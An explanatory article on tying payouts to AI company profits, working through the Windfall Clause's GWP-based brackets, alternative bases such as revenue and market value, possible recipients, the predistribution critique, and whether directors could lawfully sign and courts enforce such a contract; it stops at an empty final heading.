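# Payout Schedules Tied to AI Company Profits and Windfall-Sharing Commitments

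## How a payout can be tied to what AI companies earn

A payout schedule is a rule that sets how much a company pays out at each level of its profits, revenue or value. Income tax works similarly: people who earn more owe more, and many countries tax the top portion of income at a higher rate. Since about 2020, researchers, politicians and AI companies have proposed schedules that would pay the public more as AI companies earn more. The proposals include a contract known as the Windfall Clause, funds that hold company shares, and taxes on revenue, profit, company value or land.

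Most proposals to tie payouts to AI company earnings stem from a worry about wages. For example, if an office that spends $10 million a year on staff replaces half of that work with an AI service costing $1 million (assumed figures), its workers lose $5 million. The AI supplier takes in $1 million, and the other $4 million stays with the office's owners or goes to its customers through lower prices. If this happens across a whole economy, income moves from people who live on wages to people who own companies. Payments tied to company earnings would then grow at roughly the same time as the need for them, and they would stay small if the shift never came, so nobody has to forecast AI's effect on jobs beforehand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar link when it announced a public benefit fund in 2026. In a passage carried by Boston 25 News, it wrote that AI may create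 "enormous economic value" but could also bring "instability for many workers".

In the office example, though, workers lost $5 million and only $1 million of it reached the AI supplier, so a schedule tied to AI companies' earnings would not capture the other $4 million. The supplier's share depends on its prices, which competition pushes down. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win market share, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

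### Five choices

Whoever writes a payout schedule has to settle five things. The base is the quantity used to calculate payments. The trigger is the level of the base at which payments begin or increase. The rate is the share owed, which can stay flat or rise. The recipient might be a national treasury, every citizen in equal parts, a charity, or a fund whose managers decide later how to use the money. Legal force depends on who could make the company pay if it refused.

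Public debate tends to focus on the rate, which means little until the base it applies to is known. Recipients get less attention, and company plans are vague about them. Anthropic has said its fund might support nonprofits or send money to "specific populations". In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to people. Boston 25 News reported that the companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

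### Five bases, one invented company

Take an invented company, Larch, which sells AI services. Every figure for it here is an assumption.

*Revenue* is what customers pay during the year, before any costs. Larch's is $100 billion.

*Operating profit* is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including staff, computing and research. Larch has $100 billion in revenue and spends $80 billion on these costs, so its operating profit is $20 billion.

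*Excess profit* is profit above a normal return on the capital invested. Owners have put $150 billion into Larch, and they could have earned, say, 8% elsewhere. The normal return is 0.08 × 150 = $12 billion, so Larch's $20 billion profit includes 20 − 12 = $8 billion of excess profit. The 8% is a judgement. At 5% the excess would be $12.5 billion, and at 12% only $2 billion.

*Market value* is the share price times the number of shares. Larch has 10 billion shares at $100 each, so its market value is $1,000 billion. The share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, and this year's profit is only one indication of those.

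*Land value* is what the ground under the company's data centres and offices would fetch without the buildings. Larch's land is worth $5 billion.

Suppose that five years later revenue has tripled to $300 billion, while costs have not quite doubled, to $150 billion. Owners have $400 billion invested, the share price is $225, and the land is worth $10 billion. Operating profit is 300 − 150 = $150 billion, and excess profit is 150 − (0.08 × 400) = $118 billion.

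| Base | Year 1 | 1% of it in year 1 | Year 6 | Year 6 ÷ year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100bn | $1bn | $300bn | 3.0 |
| Operating profit | $20bn | $0.2bn | $150bn | 7.5 |
| Excess profit | $8bn | $0.08bn | $118bn | 14.75 |
| Market value | $1,000bn | $10bn | $2,250bn | 2.25 |
| Land value | $5bn | $0.05bn | $10bn | 2.0 |

To raise $1 billion in year 1, a government would need a rate of 1% on revenue, 5% on operating profit, 12.5% on excess profit, 0.1% on market value, or 20% on land value.

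As the last column shows, profit grows much faster than revenue when margins widen, which is what one would expect if AI shifts income toward owners. A charge on profit therefore tracks that shift closely, but it raises little in years when a company spends heavily to grow. Investors in year 1 had already paid for much of the growth they expected, so a charge on market value raises money early, even if the expected profits never arrive. Land value hardly changes with the company's fortunes, so it is a steady base but a poor gauge of AI profits.

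### Marginal and average rates

The marginal rate is the share owed on the next dollar above a threshold, and the average rate is the total owed divided by the whole base. People often confuse the two, which differ widely when the schedule is steep.

A hypothetical schedule on operating profit takes nothing from the first $10 billion, 10% of profit between $10 billion and $50 billion, and 30% of anything above $50 billion. In year 1, Larch earns $20 billion and owes 10% of the $10 billion above the trigger, or $1 billion. Its marginal rate is 10% and its average rate is 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. In year 6, it earns $150 billion and owes 0.10 × 40 = $4 billion on the middle tier plus 0.30 × 100 = $30 billion on the top tier. The total is $34 billion, an average rate of 22.7%, even though the marginal rate is 30%. The average rate approaches 30% as profits grow but never reaches it.

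Applying each rate only to its own slice of profit also avoids a sudden jump in what a company owes. If the 30% applied to all profit as soon as a company passed $50 billion, a company at exactly $50 billion would owe $4 billion, and one more dollar of profit would raise the bill to about $15 billion, giving the company a strong reason to keep its profit from passing $50 billion.

Most schedules apply their triggers to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how profit is divided among companies. Under the same assumed schedule, one company with $100 billion in profit owes 4 + (0.30 × 50) = $19 billion. Two companies that each make $50 billion owe $4 billion apiece, or $8 billion in total. An industry with several strong competitors would therefore pay less than a monopoly with the same total profit. A trigger fixed in dollars also shrinks relative to a growing economy, which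 is why the Windfall Clause sets its brackets as fractions of gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries in a year.

### What the bases would have yielded in the third quarter of 2026

Recent figures for Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate the choice of base. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the three months to the end of September, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Protos (2026) estimated from the price Anthropic's board had put on its shares that the company was worth roughly $1.2 trillion at the end of that quarter. Jin reported that OpenAI told investors it had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI's latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in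 Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

This example applies three invented charges to both companies: 1% of revenue, 10% of operating profit, and 1% of company value a year, or 0.25% a quarter.

| Charge (assumed rates) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | 0.01 × $16.96bn = $170m | 0.01 × $10bn = $100m |
| 10% of operating profit | loss, so $0 | loss, so $0 |
| 0.25% of value | 0.0025 × $1,200bn = $3.0bn | 0.0025 × $1,250bn = $3.1bn |

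The charge on value raises about 18 times as much from Anthropic as the charge on revenue, and the charge on profit raises nothing from either company. Much of the disagreement over how AI companies should pay the public is about which row of this table to use.

Each base also needs a definition that accountants can't manipulate, and profit is the hardest to define. For the same quarter in which it had an operating loss of $567 million, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, of about 15% (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, 2026). On that measure the company earned about 0.15 × $16.96 billion = $2.5 billion, and the 10% charge would have brought in $254 million. Protos also found a $2 billion expense in the quarter, more than three times the operating loss, for shares that Anthropic owed to charities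 to match gifts by its employees. If the company counted this as an operating cost, it would have had an operating profit without it.

Pre-tax profit can be even more misleading. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, but its loss before tax was about $80.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company had issued notes that convert into its shares, and the liability it had to record for them grew as its valuation rose, producing a large loss on paper. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A schedule based on pre-tax profit, as the Windfall Clause is, would need rules for such items.

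Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which makes it a less safe basis for payouts than it looks. When a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole sale, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (assumed figures), Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI could record $80, so a revenue levy would charge them differently for the same business. "Annualized revenue", which companies like to publicise, is even less exact. OpenAI calculates it by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Its figure was $50 billion at the end of November, compared with $40 billion if its actual third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four.

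Finally, a company's value depends on which shares are counted and on what day. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November, and its closing price of $126 on December 4 made it worth about $1.66 trillion, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Is a Must-Own Stock* (2026) gives $2.26 trillion at about the same price because it uses the fully diluted count, which adds shares the company is likely to issue later, such as those promised to employees. The assumed quarterly charge would be $4.15 billion on the smaller figure and $5.65 billion on the larger. The date matters nearly as much. The stock touched both $115.10 and $73.85 in its first seven trading sessions, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). A private company such as OpenAI has no daily share price, only the valuation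 investors agree to in a financing round. OpenAI initially sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its current round, according to Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

### Shares are not yet cash

Several plans would give the public an equity stake, meaning ownership of part of a company, instead of a yearly payment. A stake resembles a schedule with no trigger and a flat rate. Whoever owns 5% of Larch has a claim on 5% of whatever Larch pays its owners, in good years and bad. In year 1 that stake is worth 0.05 × $1,000 billion = $50 billion, but none of it can pay for a school or a monthly cheque until Larch pays its owners or the public sells some of its shares.

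If Larch paid its shareholders $4 billion in total dividends, the stake would bring in $0.2 billion, or 0.4% of the stake's paper value. Young, growing companies often pay no dividend. Anthropic does not plan to pay one in the near term, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026).

Otherwise the holder has to sell shares. Selling 4% of the holding each year would raise $2 billion in the first year, but after ten years the stake would have shrunk from 5% of the company to 5% × 0.96¹⁰, or about 3.3%. Dilution, the fall in each owner's percentage when a company issues new shares, also shrinks the stake. If Larch issued 1 billion new shares on top of its 10 billion, the public's 500 million shares would go from 5% of the company to about 4.5%. Norway's fund started with cash from petroleum instead of shares, used it to buy shares in thousands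 of companies, and now manages well over $2 trillion, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026).

A public fund's rights would also depend on the kind of share it held. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no right to any money, while Class N shares carry the normal financial rights and almost no votes. A fund that held Class N shares would get its part of the gains but have almost no say in how the company earned them.

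### Pledge, contract, charter, tax

A pledge is a public statement of intent that outsiders usually cannot enforce. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told the Associated Press that this reflected "an intention to do things in the future". The Windfall Clause would be a contract, so the other party could sue if the company failed to pay. A provision in a company's charter, its founding document, binds the directors until someone with the necessary votes amends it. Anthropic's charter, for example, makes the company's purpose the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A tax applies without the companies' agreement and lasts until a legislature repeals it. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one in June 2026, a 50% levy payable in shares.

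## The Windfall Clause and its schedule of payments

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company agrees in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom's colleagues at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but held back because they were unsure whether company directors could lawfully promise to give away money that would otherwise go to shareholders. Cullen O'Keefe researched that question there as an intern in the summer of 2018, concluded that directors could, and went on to lead the project. He tells the story in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause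 with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) described the plan in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out at length in a report with the same title. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe was working there by the time it appeared.

The plan responds to the possibility that one or a few AI companies could earn a large share of the world's income. O'Keefe and colleagues consider profits on this scale unlikely but not implausible. Most of the money would go to the companies' shareholders. A government could tax it, but would probably spend the proceeds on its own citizens, and most countries will not have a leading AI company to tax. A contract could direct the money to people in any country.

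### What a company would promise

A company that signs would owe money to the other party to the contract, a distributor that would spend the money or pass it on. Payments would be based on the company's profit before income tax in a single year, including its subsidiaries' profits. O'Keefe and colleagues divide that profit by gross world product (GWP) for the same year, using estimates from an outside body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. They treat 1% of GWP as a rough threshold for windfall profits. In a talk on the project as it stood in 2019, O'Keefe described this as more than an AI developer could expect to earn without a fundamental breakthrough.

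The report lists six criteria for a good schedule:

- *Transparency.* Outsiders should find it easy to check whether a company has paid what it owes.
- *Scale-sensitivity.* The amount should depend on the size of the world economy.
- *Adequacy.* Payments should be large enough to make a real difference to problems such as unemployment and inequality.
- *Pre-windfall commitment.* Companies should pay small amounts before their profits reach windfall levels.
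- *Incentive alignment.* A company should always be better off earning more. Otherwise it might hold its profit down, for example by buying equipment it doesn't need.
- *Competitiveness.* Signing should not leave a company unable to invest or to compete with rivals that have not signed.

Adequacy conflicts with competitiveness, since a company can't invest the money it gives away. Pre-windfall commitment also has a drawback, as O'Keefe and colleagues concede that early payments could make it harder to persuade companies to sign. They still favor early payments, partly because a company that has paid small sums for years gets used to paying and would struggle to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding. Early payments would also push distributors to set up their procedures while little money is at stake, when people are more likely to argue about the merits of a procedure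 than about their own share.

### The brackets

The schedule works like a progressive income tax, with a marginal rate for each bracket of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call it an illustrative proof of concept for others to build on and think it unlikely to be the best version. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be "very surprised if this was ultimately the right way to do this".

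The dollar column in this table assumes a GWP of $128 trillion, the 2026 figure in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the October forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Annual profit in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | up to $128bn |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $128bn to $1.28tn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.28tn to $12.8tn |
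| 10% to 100% | 50% | above $12.8tn |

Written as a formula, with *s* for profit and *w* for the payment, both as percentages of GWP:

- if *s* is 0.1 or less, *w* = 0
- if *s* is between 0.1 and 1, *w* = 0.01 × (*s* − 0.1)
- if *s* is between 1 and 10, *w* = 0.009 + 0.20 × (*s* − 1)
- if *s* is above 10, *w* = 1.809 + 0.50 × (*s* − 10)

The constants 0.009 and 1.809 are what a company owes on the brackets it has already filled.

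The 1% rate roughly matches the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. The 50% rate applies to a company so large that it would have few competitors. At a 20% profit margin, a company with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would have revenue equal to half of gross world product.

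In the first of the report's two examples, a company's profit is 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009% of GWP on the next 0.9%, and 0.20 × 1 = 0.2% on the last 1%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of its profit.

The second example is set in 2060, around when the median AI expert in one survey expected machines to outperform people at every task. The company earns $5 trillion in 2010 dollars, an amount chosen for ease of illustration, and GWP is $268 trillion, based on an OECD forecast. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It owes $24.12 billion on the next $2,412 billion, which is taxed at 1% and brings profit up to 1% of GWP. It owes $464 billion on the remaining $2,320 billion, at a rate of 20%. The total is $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its profit.

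The same arithmetic gives the average rate at other levels of profit. The payments in dollars again assume a GWP of $128 trillion.

| Profit (% of GWP) | Payment (% of GWP) | Payment in dollars | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009% | $11.5bn | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.009 + 0.20 × 4 = 0.809% | $1,036bn | 16.2% |
| 10% | 0.009 + 0.20 × 9 = 1.809% | $2,316bn | 18.1% |
| 20% | 1.809 + 0.50 × 10 = 6.809% | $8,716bn | 34.0% |

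A company that had just reached 1% of GWP would be earning $1.28 trillion a year and giving away less than one cent of each dollar. Above that level, it would give away 20 cents of each additional dollar, so it would still gain by growing.

### The trigger in 2026

O'Keefe and colleagues compared the trigger with company profits in 2018, when GWP was $85.8 trillion and 0.1% of it was $85.8 billion. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had a larger profit, at $111 billion, and it would have owed 0.01 × (111 − 85.8) = $0.25 billion. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about 0.07% of GWP, and would have owed nothing. These figures are profits after tax, but the clause applies to profit before tax. Aramco paid roughly half its profit to the Saudi state in income tax, so its pre-tax profit was around twice as large, which would have put it further into the 1% bracket.

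The trigger has risen by almost half since then, to $128 billion, and Aramco's $111 billion would no longer reach it. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Saudi Aramco have all recently earned between about $100 billion and $200 billion a year before tax, so they are near or past the trigger. The profits in the next table are assumed round numbers that span that range and go a little beyond it.

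| Pre-tax profit (assumed) | Share of GWP | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0.08% | $0 |
| $150bn | 0.12% | 0.01 × (150 − 128) = $0.22bn |
| $200bn | 0.16% | 0.01 × (200 − 128) = $0.72bn |
| $300bn | 0.23% | 0.01 × (300 − 128) = $1.72bn |

Under the schedule, even a company with $300 billion in profit would owe less than the $2 billion that Anthropic recorded in one quarter of 2026 for shares it owed to charities. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, because both made operating losses that quarter.

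What a company owes also depends on how the contract defines GWP. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, projected 2026 world output of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The trigger would be $126 billion under the first measure and $223 billion under the second. A company earning $200 billion would owe $0.74 billion under the first and nothing under the second.

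The choice of GWP measure would matter far more at windfall levels. For profits between 1% and 10% of GWP, the formula simplifies to 20% of profit minus 0.191% of GWP. A company with an assumed profit of $2.5 trillion would owe $259 billion (500 − 241) at market exchange rates, but $75 billion (500 − 425) on the price-adjusted measure. The report's comparison with 2018 uses the World Bank's current-dollar series, which relies on market rates. A real contract would have to specify which measure applies.

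### One giant or ten rivals

The clause, like most schedules, applies to each company separately, and this greatly affects the total owed at windfall levels. If AI companies together earned 9% of GWP, or $11.5 trillion, and all of them had signed, the total would depend heavily on how those profits were divided among them.

| How the 9% divides | Each company owes (% of GWP) | Together | In dollars |
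|---|---|---|---|
| 1 company with 9% | 0.009 + 0.20 × 8 = 1.609% | 1.609% | $2,060bn |
| 3 companies with 3% each | 0.009 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.409% | 1.227% | $1,571bn |
| 10 companies with 0.9% each | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008% | 0.08% | $102bn |
| 90 companies with 0.1% each | 0% | 0% | $0 |

A single company would pay about twenty times as much as ten rivals with the same combined profit. This is partly deliberate, because O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly worried about extreme concentration. Competition would also usually lower prices and profits, so customers would get some of the gains directly, and ten rivals might never earn 9% of GWP together. But if they did, workers who lost their jobs to ten companies would be no better off than if they had lost them to one. The owners might not differ much either, because the same investment funds and wealthy families often hold shares in several competing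 companies.

A company with profits of 1.8% of GWP would also have a strong reason to break itself up. It would owe 0.009 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.169% of GWP, or $216 billion, as one company, but a combined 0.016%, or $20 billion, as two companies with profits of 0.9% each. Counting the profits of subsidiaries, as the report recommends, would stop a company from reducing its payment by splitting only on paper. That rule might not cover a company that gave its shareholders stock in a fully separate business, so the contract would need a rule for that too.

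One remedy would be to apply the brackets to the signatories' combined profits and divide the bill in proportion to each company's profit. In the example, every company would then pay 1.609 ÷ 9 = 17.9% of its profit, however many there were. But each company's bill would depend on its rivals' profits, which would be hard to plan for and might make signing less attractive.

### Other ways to set the payment

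O'Keefe and colleagues describe several alternatives to their function. The simplest keep profit as the base and change the brackets, or replace them with a rate that rises smoothly. They also suggest that a company with a better chance of reaching windfall profits could promise a smaller share, because the same promise would cost it more in expectation.

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he was increasingly drawn to a trigger based on market value. A company can lower its reported profit by spending more, but it has little reason to lower its own share price. With this trigger, however, a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit. The brackets would also need new numbers. Anthropic's market value of about $1.66 trillion on December 4 was 1.3% of GWP. If the brackets applied to that figure unchanged, the company would owe 11.5 + 0.20 × (1,660 − 1,280) = $87.5 billion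 a year, more than its annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third-quarter pace.

Under another variant, the company would pay in shares. It might issue new shares to a nonprofit when its profits or market value passed a set level, or give the nonprofit bonds in advance that turn into shares only if windfall profits arrive. A company with 10 billion shares that had promised a tenth of itself would issue 1.11 billion new ones, since 1.11 ÷ 11.11 = 10%. From then on, the nonprofit would receive a tenth of any dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues see shares as a possible answer to the worry that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, because a signatory could still raise money by selling new investors shares with a claim on profits ahead of the nonprofit's. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that the nonprofit's shares carry no votes, partly to avoid legal complications over who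 controls the company.

The report also considers a cap on what each share can earn, with anything above the cap going to the public. OpenAI's early investors had such a cap. A cap targets the people who would gain most from a windfall, but once their shares reached it, they would receive nothing more however well the company did.

Finally, a schedule could take account of taxes, which the illustrative one ignores. Suppose a US company pays 21% federal tax and can deduct the whole windfall payment from its taxable income. It would keep 63 cents of each additional dollar in the 20% bracket (0.80 × 0.79) and 39.5 cents in the 50% bracket (0.50 × 0.79). With no deduction, it would keep 59 cents and 29 cents, respectively. US law limits a company's charitable deductions to 10% of taxable income, so very large payments would be only partly deductible if they counted as donations. O'Keefe and colleagues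 tentatively suggest that a well-designed tax should replace the payment, with an independent body judging whether a tax qualifies. They would not let a poorly designed national tax replace a clause that was paying people around the world.

### Who would receive the money

The report leaves the choice of recipients open. Its criteria for a distributor are effective spending, accountability, public legitimacy and acceptability to the companies that sign, and it outlines three possible distributors that might meet them.

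The *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would be a board of experts in fields such as public health and economics that makes grants to projects backed by good evidence. Most of its design is meant to stop anyone from capturing the money. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The fund's charter could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who neglected its purpose, because the state officials who normally police charities often have little incentive to do so.

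The *Windfall Trust* would make everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe developed it with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. To keep it manageable, he suggested splitting the trust into separate trusts of about 100,000 people each, or 80,000 trusts for eight billion people. The trust could also offer to buy the company or some of its assets, which would return part of the money to investors and might make signing more appealing.

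The *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to apply AI to goals that governments have already agreed on, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, hunger and health. An oversight body would create, monitor and close the teams according to their results. Its members might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

The choice between these depends heavily on how much money there is. On the illustrative schedule, a company with a profit of about $2.5 trillion would owe 0.2% of GWP, or 0.002 × $128 trillion = $256 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that is $32 each for the year, which would not replace anyone's wages. At a profit of 10% of GWP the payment would be $289 per person, and at 20% it would be $1,089.

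As charity, however, these sums are huge. The $488 billion in the report's 2060 example is more than Americans gave to all charities in 2018. If the $256 billion went only to the poorest billion people, each would receive $256 instead of $32. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that equal cash payments should be the whole plan even with more money, citing estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. Their doubt is justified, at least for profits of a few percent of GWP, because a grant-making fund could do a great deal with that money, while a universal trust would send most people in rich countries a sum they would hardly notice.

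### The objection that it acts too late

All of these payments arrive after a company has become extraordinarily rich, which is Saffron Huang and Sam Manning's main criticism in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They favor predistribution, meaning policy that prevents extreme inequality from developing instead of compensating people for it afterwards.

Part of their case is that a company earning 1% of GWP or more would have enough influence to overturn, evade or ignore a contract it had signed years earlier. Even if it paid, whatever had concentrated the wealth would continue to concentrate it. Their example is a company with profits of 10% of GWP, which they say would give away about 1.81% of those profits. The schedule would actually take 1.81% of GWP, which is about 18% of the profits, but the company would still keep about 82% of its profit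 before tax.

Huang and Manning also doubt that any company would earn enough to trigger large payments. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of gross world product at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government later broke it up. Huang and Manning expect governments to split, regulate or nationalise a company long before its profits reached 1% of gross world product. That is not certain. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that US antitrust law does not forbid a company from having a monopoly, only from gaining or keeping one by anticompetitive conduct. If AI's costs favour a single supplier, a company could dominate the market without breaking that law.

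The Collective Intelligence Project suggests earlier measures. Governments could encourage AI companies to list on stock exchanges so more people can own shares in them, and could strengthen the bargaining position of the workers whose labour goes into AI. Countries could pool computing power and invest in the internet access that over a billion people still lack. Developers could build tools that extend what workers can do, instead of tools that compete with them. Huang and Manning acknowledge that favouring widely accessible AI assistants over services for large companies could slow growth for a time.

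O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated much of this. They present the clause as one tool among several, designed for a narrow set of unlikely futures, and support taxes and other public measures alongside it. They also argue that the clause could do some good without paying out, because people who knew they would share in a windfall might fear AI less. This effect is hard to test, and a likely payment of $32 a year may not reassure many people. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary, so the two approaches are compatible.

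Lower thresholds would answer part of the objection. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe 0.20 × 72 = $14.4 billion a year, compared with $0.72 billion on the illustrative schedule. But the clause is voluntary, and companies already earning profits on that scale would owe the most under such a schedule. With the current late trigger, signing costs a company very little unless it earns profits that it probably does not expect.

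## Whether a Windfall Clause could be enforced

A company could sign the Windfall Clause today at almost no cost, then owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year if its profits ever reached windfall levels. The low initial cost helps directors justify signing, because courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. But the size of the later payments gives the company a strong reason to get out of the commitment.

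### Directors' power to sign

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, so O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on its law. Delaware companies may give to charity, but their directors must act in the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake, even if the decision turned out badly. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. A director on the payroll of the charity that received the money would probably lose this protection.

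Delaware courts also expect a gift to be reasonable in size, and they use the 10% limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide. The only Delaware case on the point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned a company's gift to a museum. One side valued it at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved it without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court agreed.

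On the illustrative schedule, a company would pay more than 10% of its profit once it earned more than 1.91% of GWP, or about $2.4 trillion in 2026. A company earning 5% of GWP would pay 16.2% of its profit, still within the range argued over in *Sullivan*. A company earning 20% of GWP would pay 34%, and nothing in the case law suggests that a Delaware court would call a gift of that size reasonable.

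O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should look at the expected cost on the day of signing, meaning the payment multiplied by the chance of owing it, discounted for the wait. They compare the clause to stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the board granted them, though $5.3 billion would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company.

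Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, because they must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with its purpose in its charter. Google DeepMind's website also states a mission to "benefit humanity" (cited in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*), but its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, so Alphabet's directors would have to rely on the business judgment rule.

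### The $649 million estimate

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost for an example company that would owe $488.12 billion a year from 2060. They assumed that the payments would continue forever at that level and that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits. They discounted future payments by 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software companies require.

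- Value in 2019 if the payments were certain: 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = $64.9 billion
- Value at a 1% chance: 0.01 × 64.9 = $0.649 billion, or $649 million

Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million in 2010 dollars. A company with a 1% chance of a windfall would therefore be promising about 57% more than that, or $650 million, as a one-time commitment. This estimate discounts at 10% by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, raises it to $1.08 billion, which doesn't change the argument much.

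The probability and the date matter much more. This table keeps the same payment and method, and the 10-year wait is an assumption.

| Chance of a windfall | 41 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.65bn | $17bn |
| 5% | $3.2bn | $85bn |
| 10% | $6.5bn | $170bn |
| 50% | $32bn | $851bn |

Directors could defend $0.65 billion as the price of good relations with staff, customers and governments, but $170 billion would be much harder to defend on those grounds. A company with a 10% chance of a windfall within ten years would also be worth far more, so the promise might still cost a modest share of its value. But goodwill would not grow in proportion, and shareholders would have far more reason to object. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking".

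Anthropic's market value was about $1.66 trillion in December 2026. At a 10% required return, that is what investors would pay for a steady $166 billion a year forever. A company earning that much before tax would owe only 0.01 × (166 − 128) = $0.38 billion a year under the clause. But investors are pricing a wide range of outcomes, and nearly all the cost of the clause comes from the most extreme ones.

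If directors do sign a Windfall Clause, shareholders have little time to object. Delaware courts usually allow about three years from the wrongful act to challenge a breach of directors' duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed, because any wrong had occurred when the company took on the obligation. A shareholder who first objected when payments under the clause began would probably be too late. Courts are also reluctant to block payments to an innocent party with a contractual right to them.

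### What a court would award

The clause must be legally binding to be enforceable. American courts have traditionally favored enforcing promises to charities, even when the charity gives nothing in return, although California and New York also require that someone acted on the promise. English law will enforce a one-sided promise made in a deed, a formal document, but with weaker remedies. The simple fix is for the distributor to promise something in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the company's gifts.

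Once windfall profits appear in the company's accounts, the distributor's claim is fairly simple, because anyone can work out the amount. The claim is much harder if the company breaks the contract earlier, for example by selling the technology that would have produced the windfall.

English courts try to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. They compensate only for losses that both sides could have foreseen at signing as "not unlikely" to result from a breach. When a loss depends on things that never happened, the judge estimates the chances and ignores any that amount to "remote speculation". A claim that a company was about to earn 1% of the world's output might seem speculative until the year it happened. The distributor would have to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

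The distributor might prefer specific performance, a court order requiring the company to do what it promised. English judges grant it at their discretion, mostly for things that money can't replace, such as a particular piece of land. The Windfall Clause is a promise to pay money, so a judge might well decide that damages were enough. An English court also will not make the order if the distributor gave nothing in return, or if the company would have to break a contract with an innocent third party.

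### When breaking the contract is cheaper

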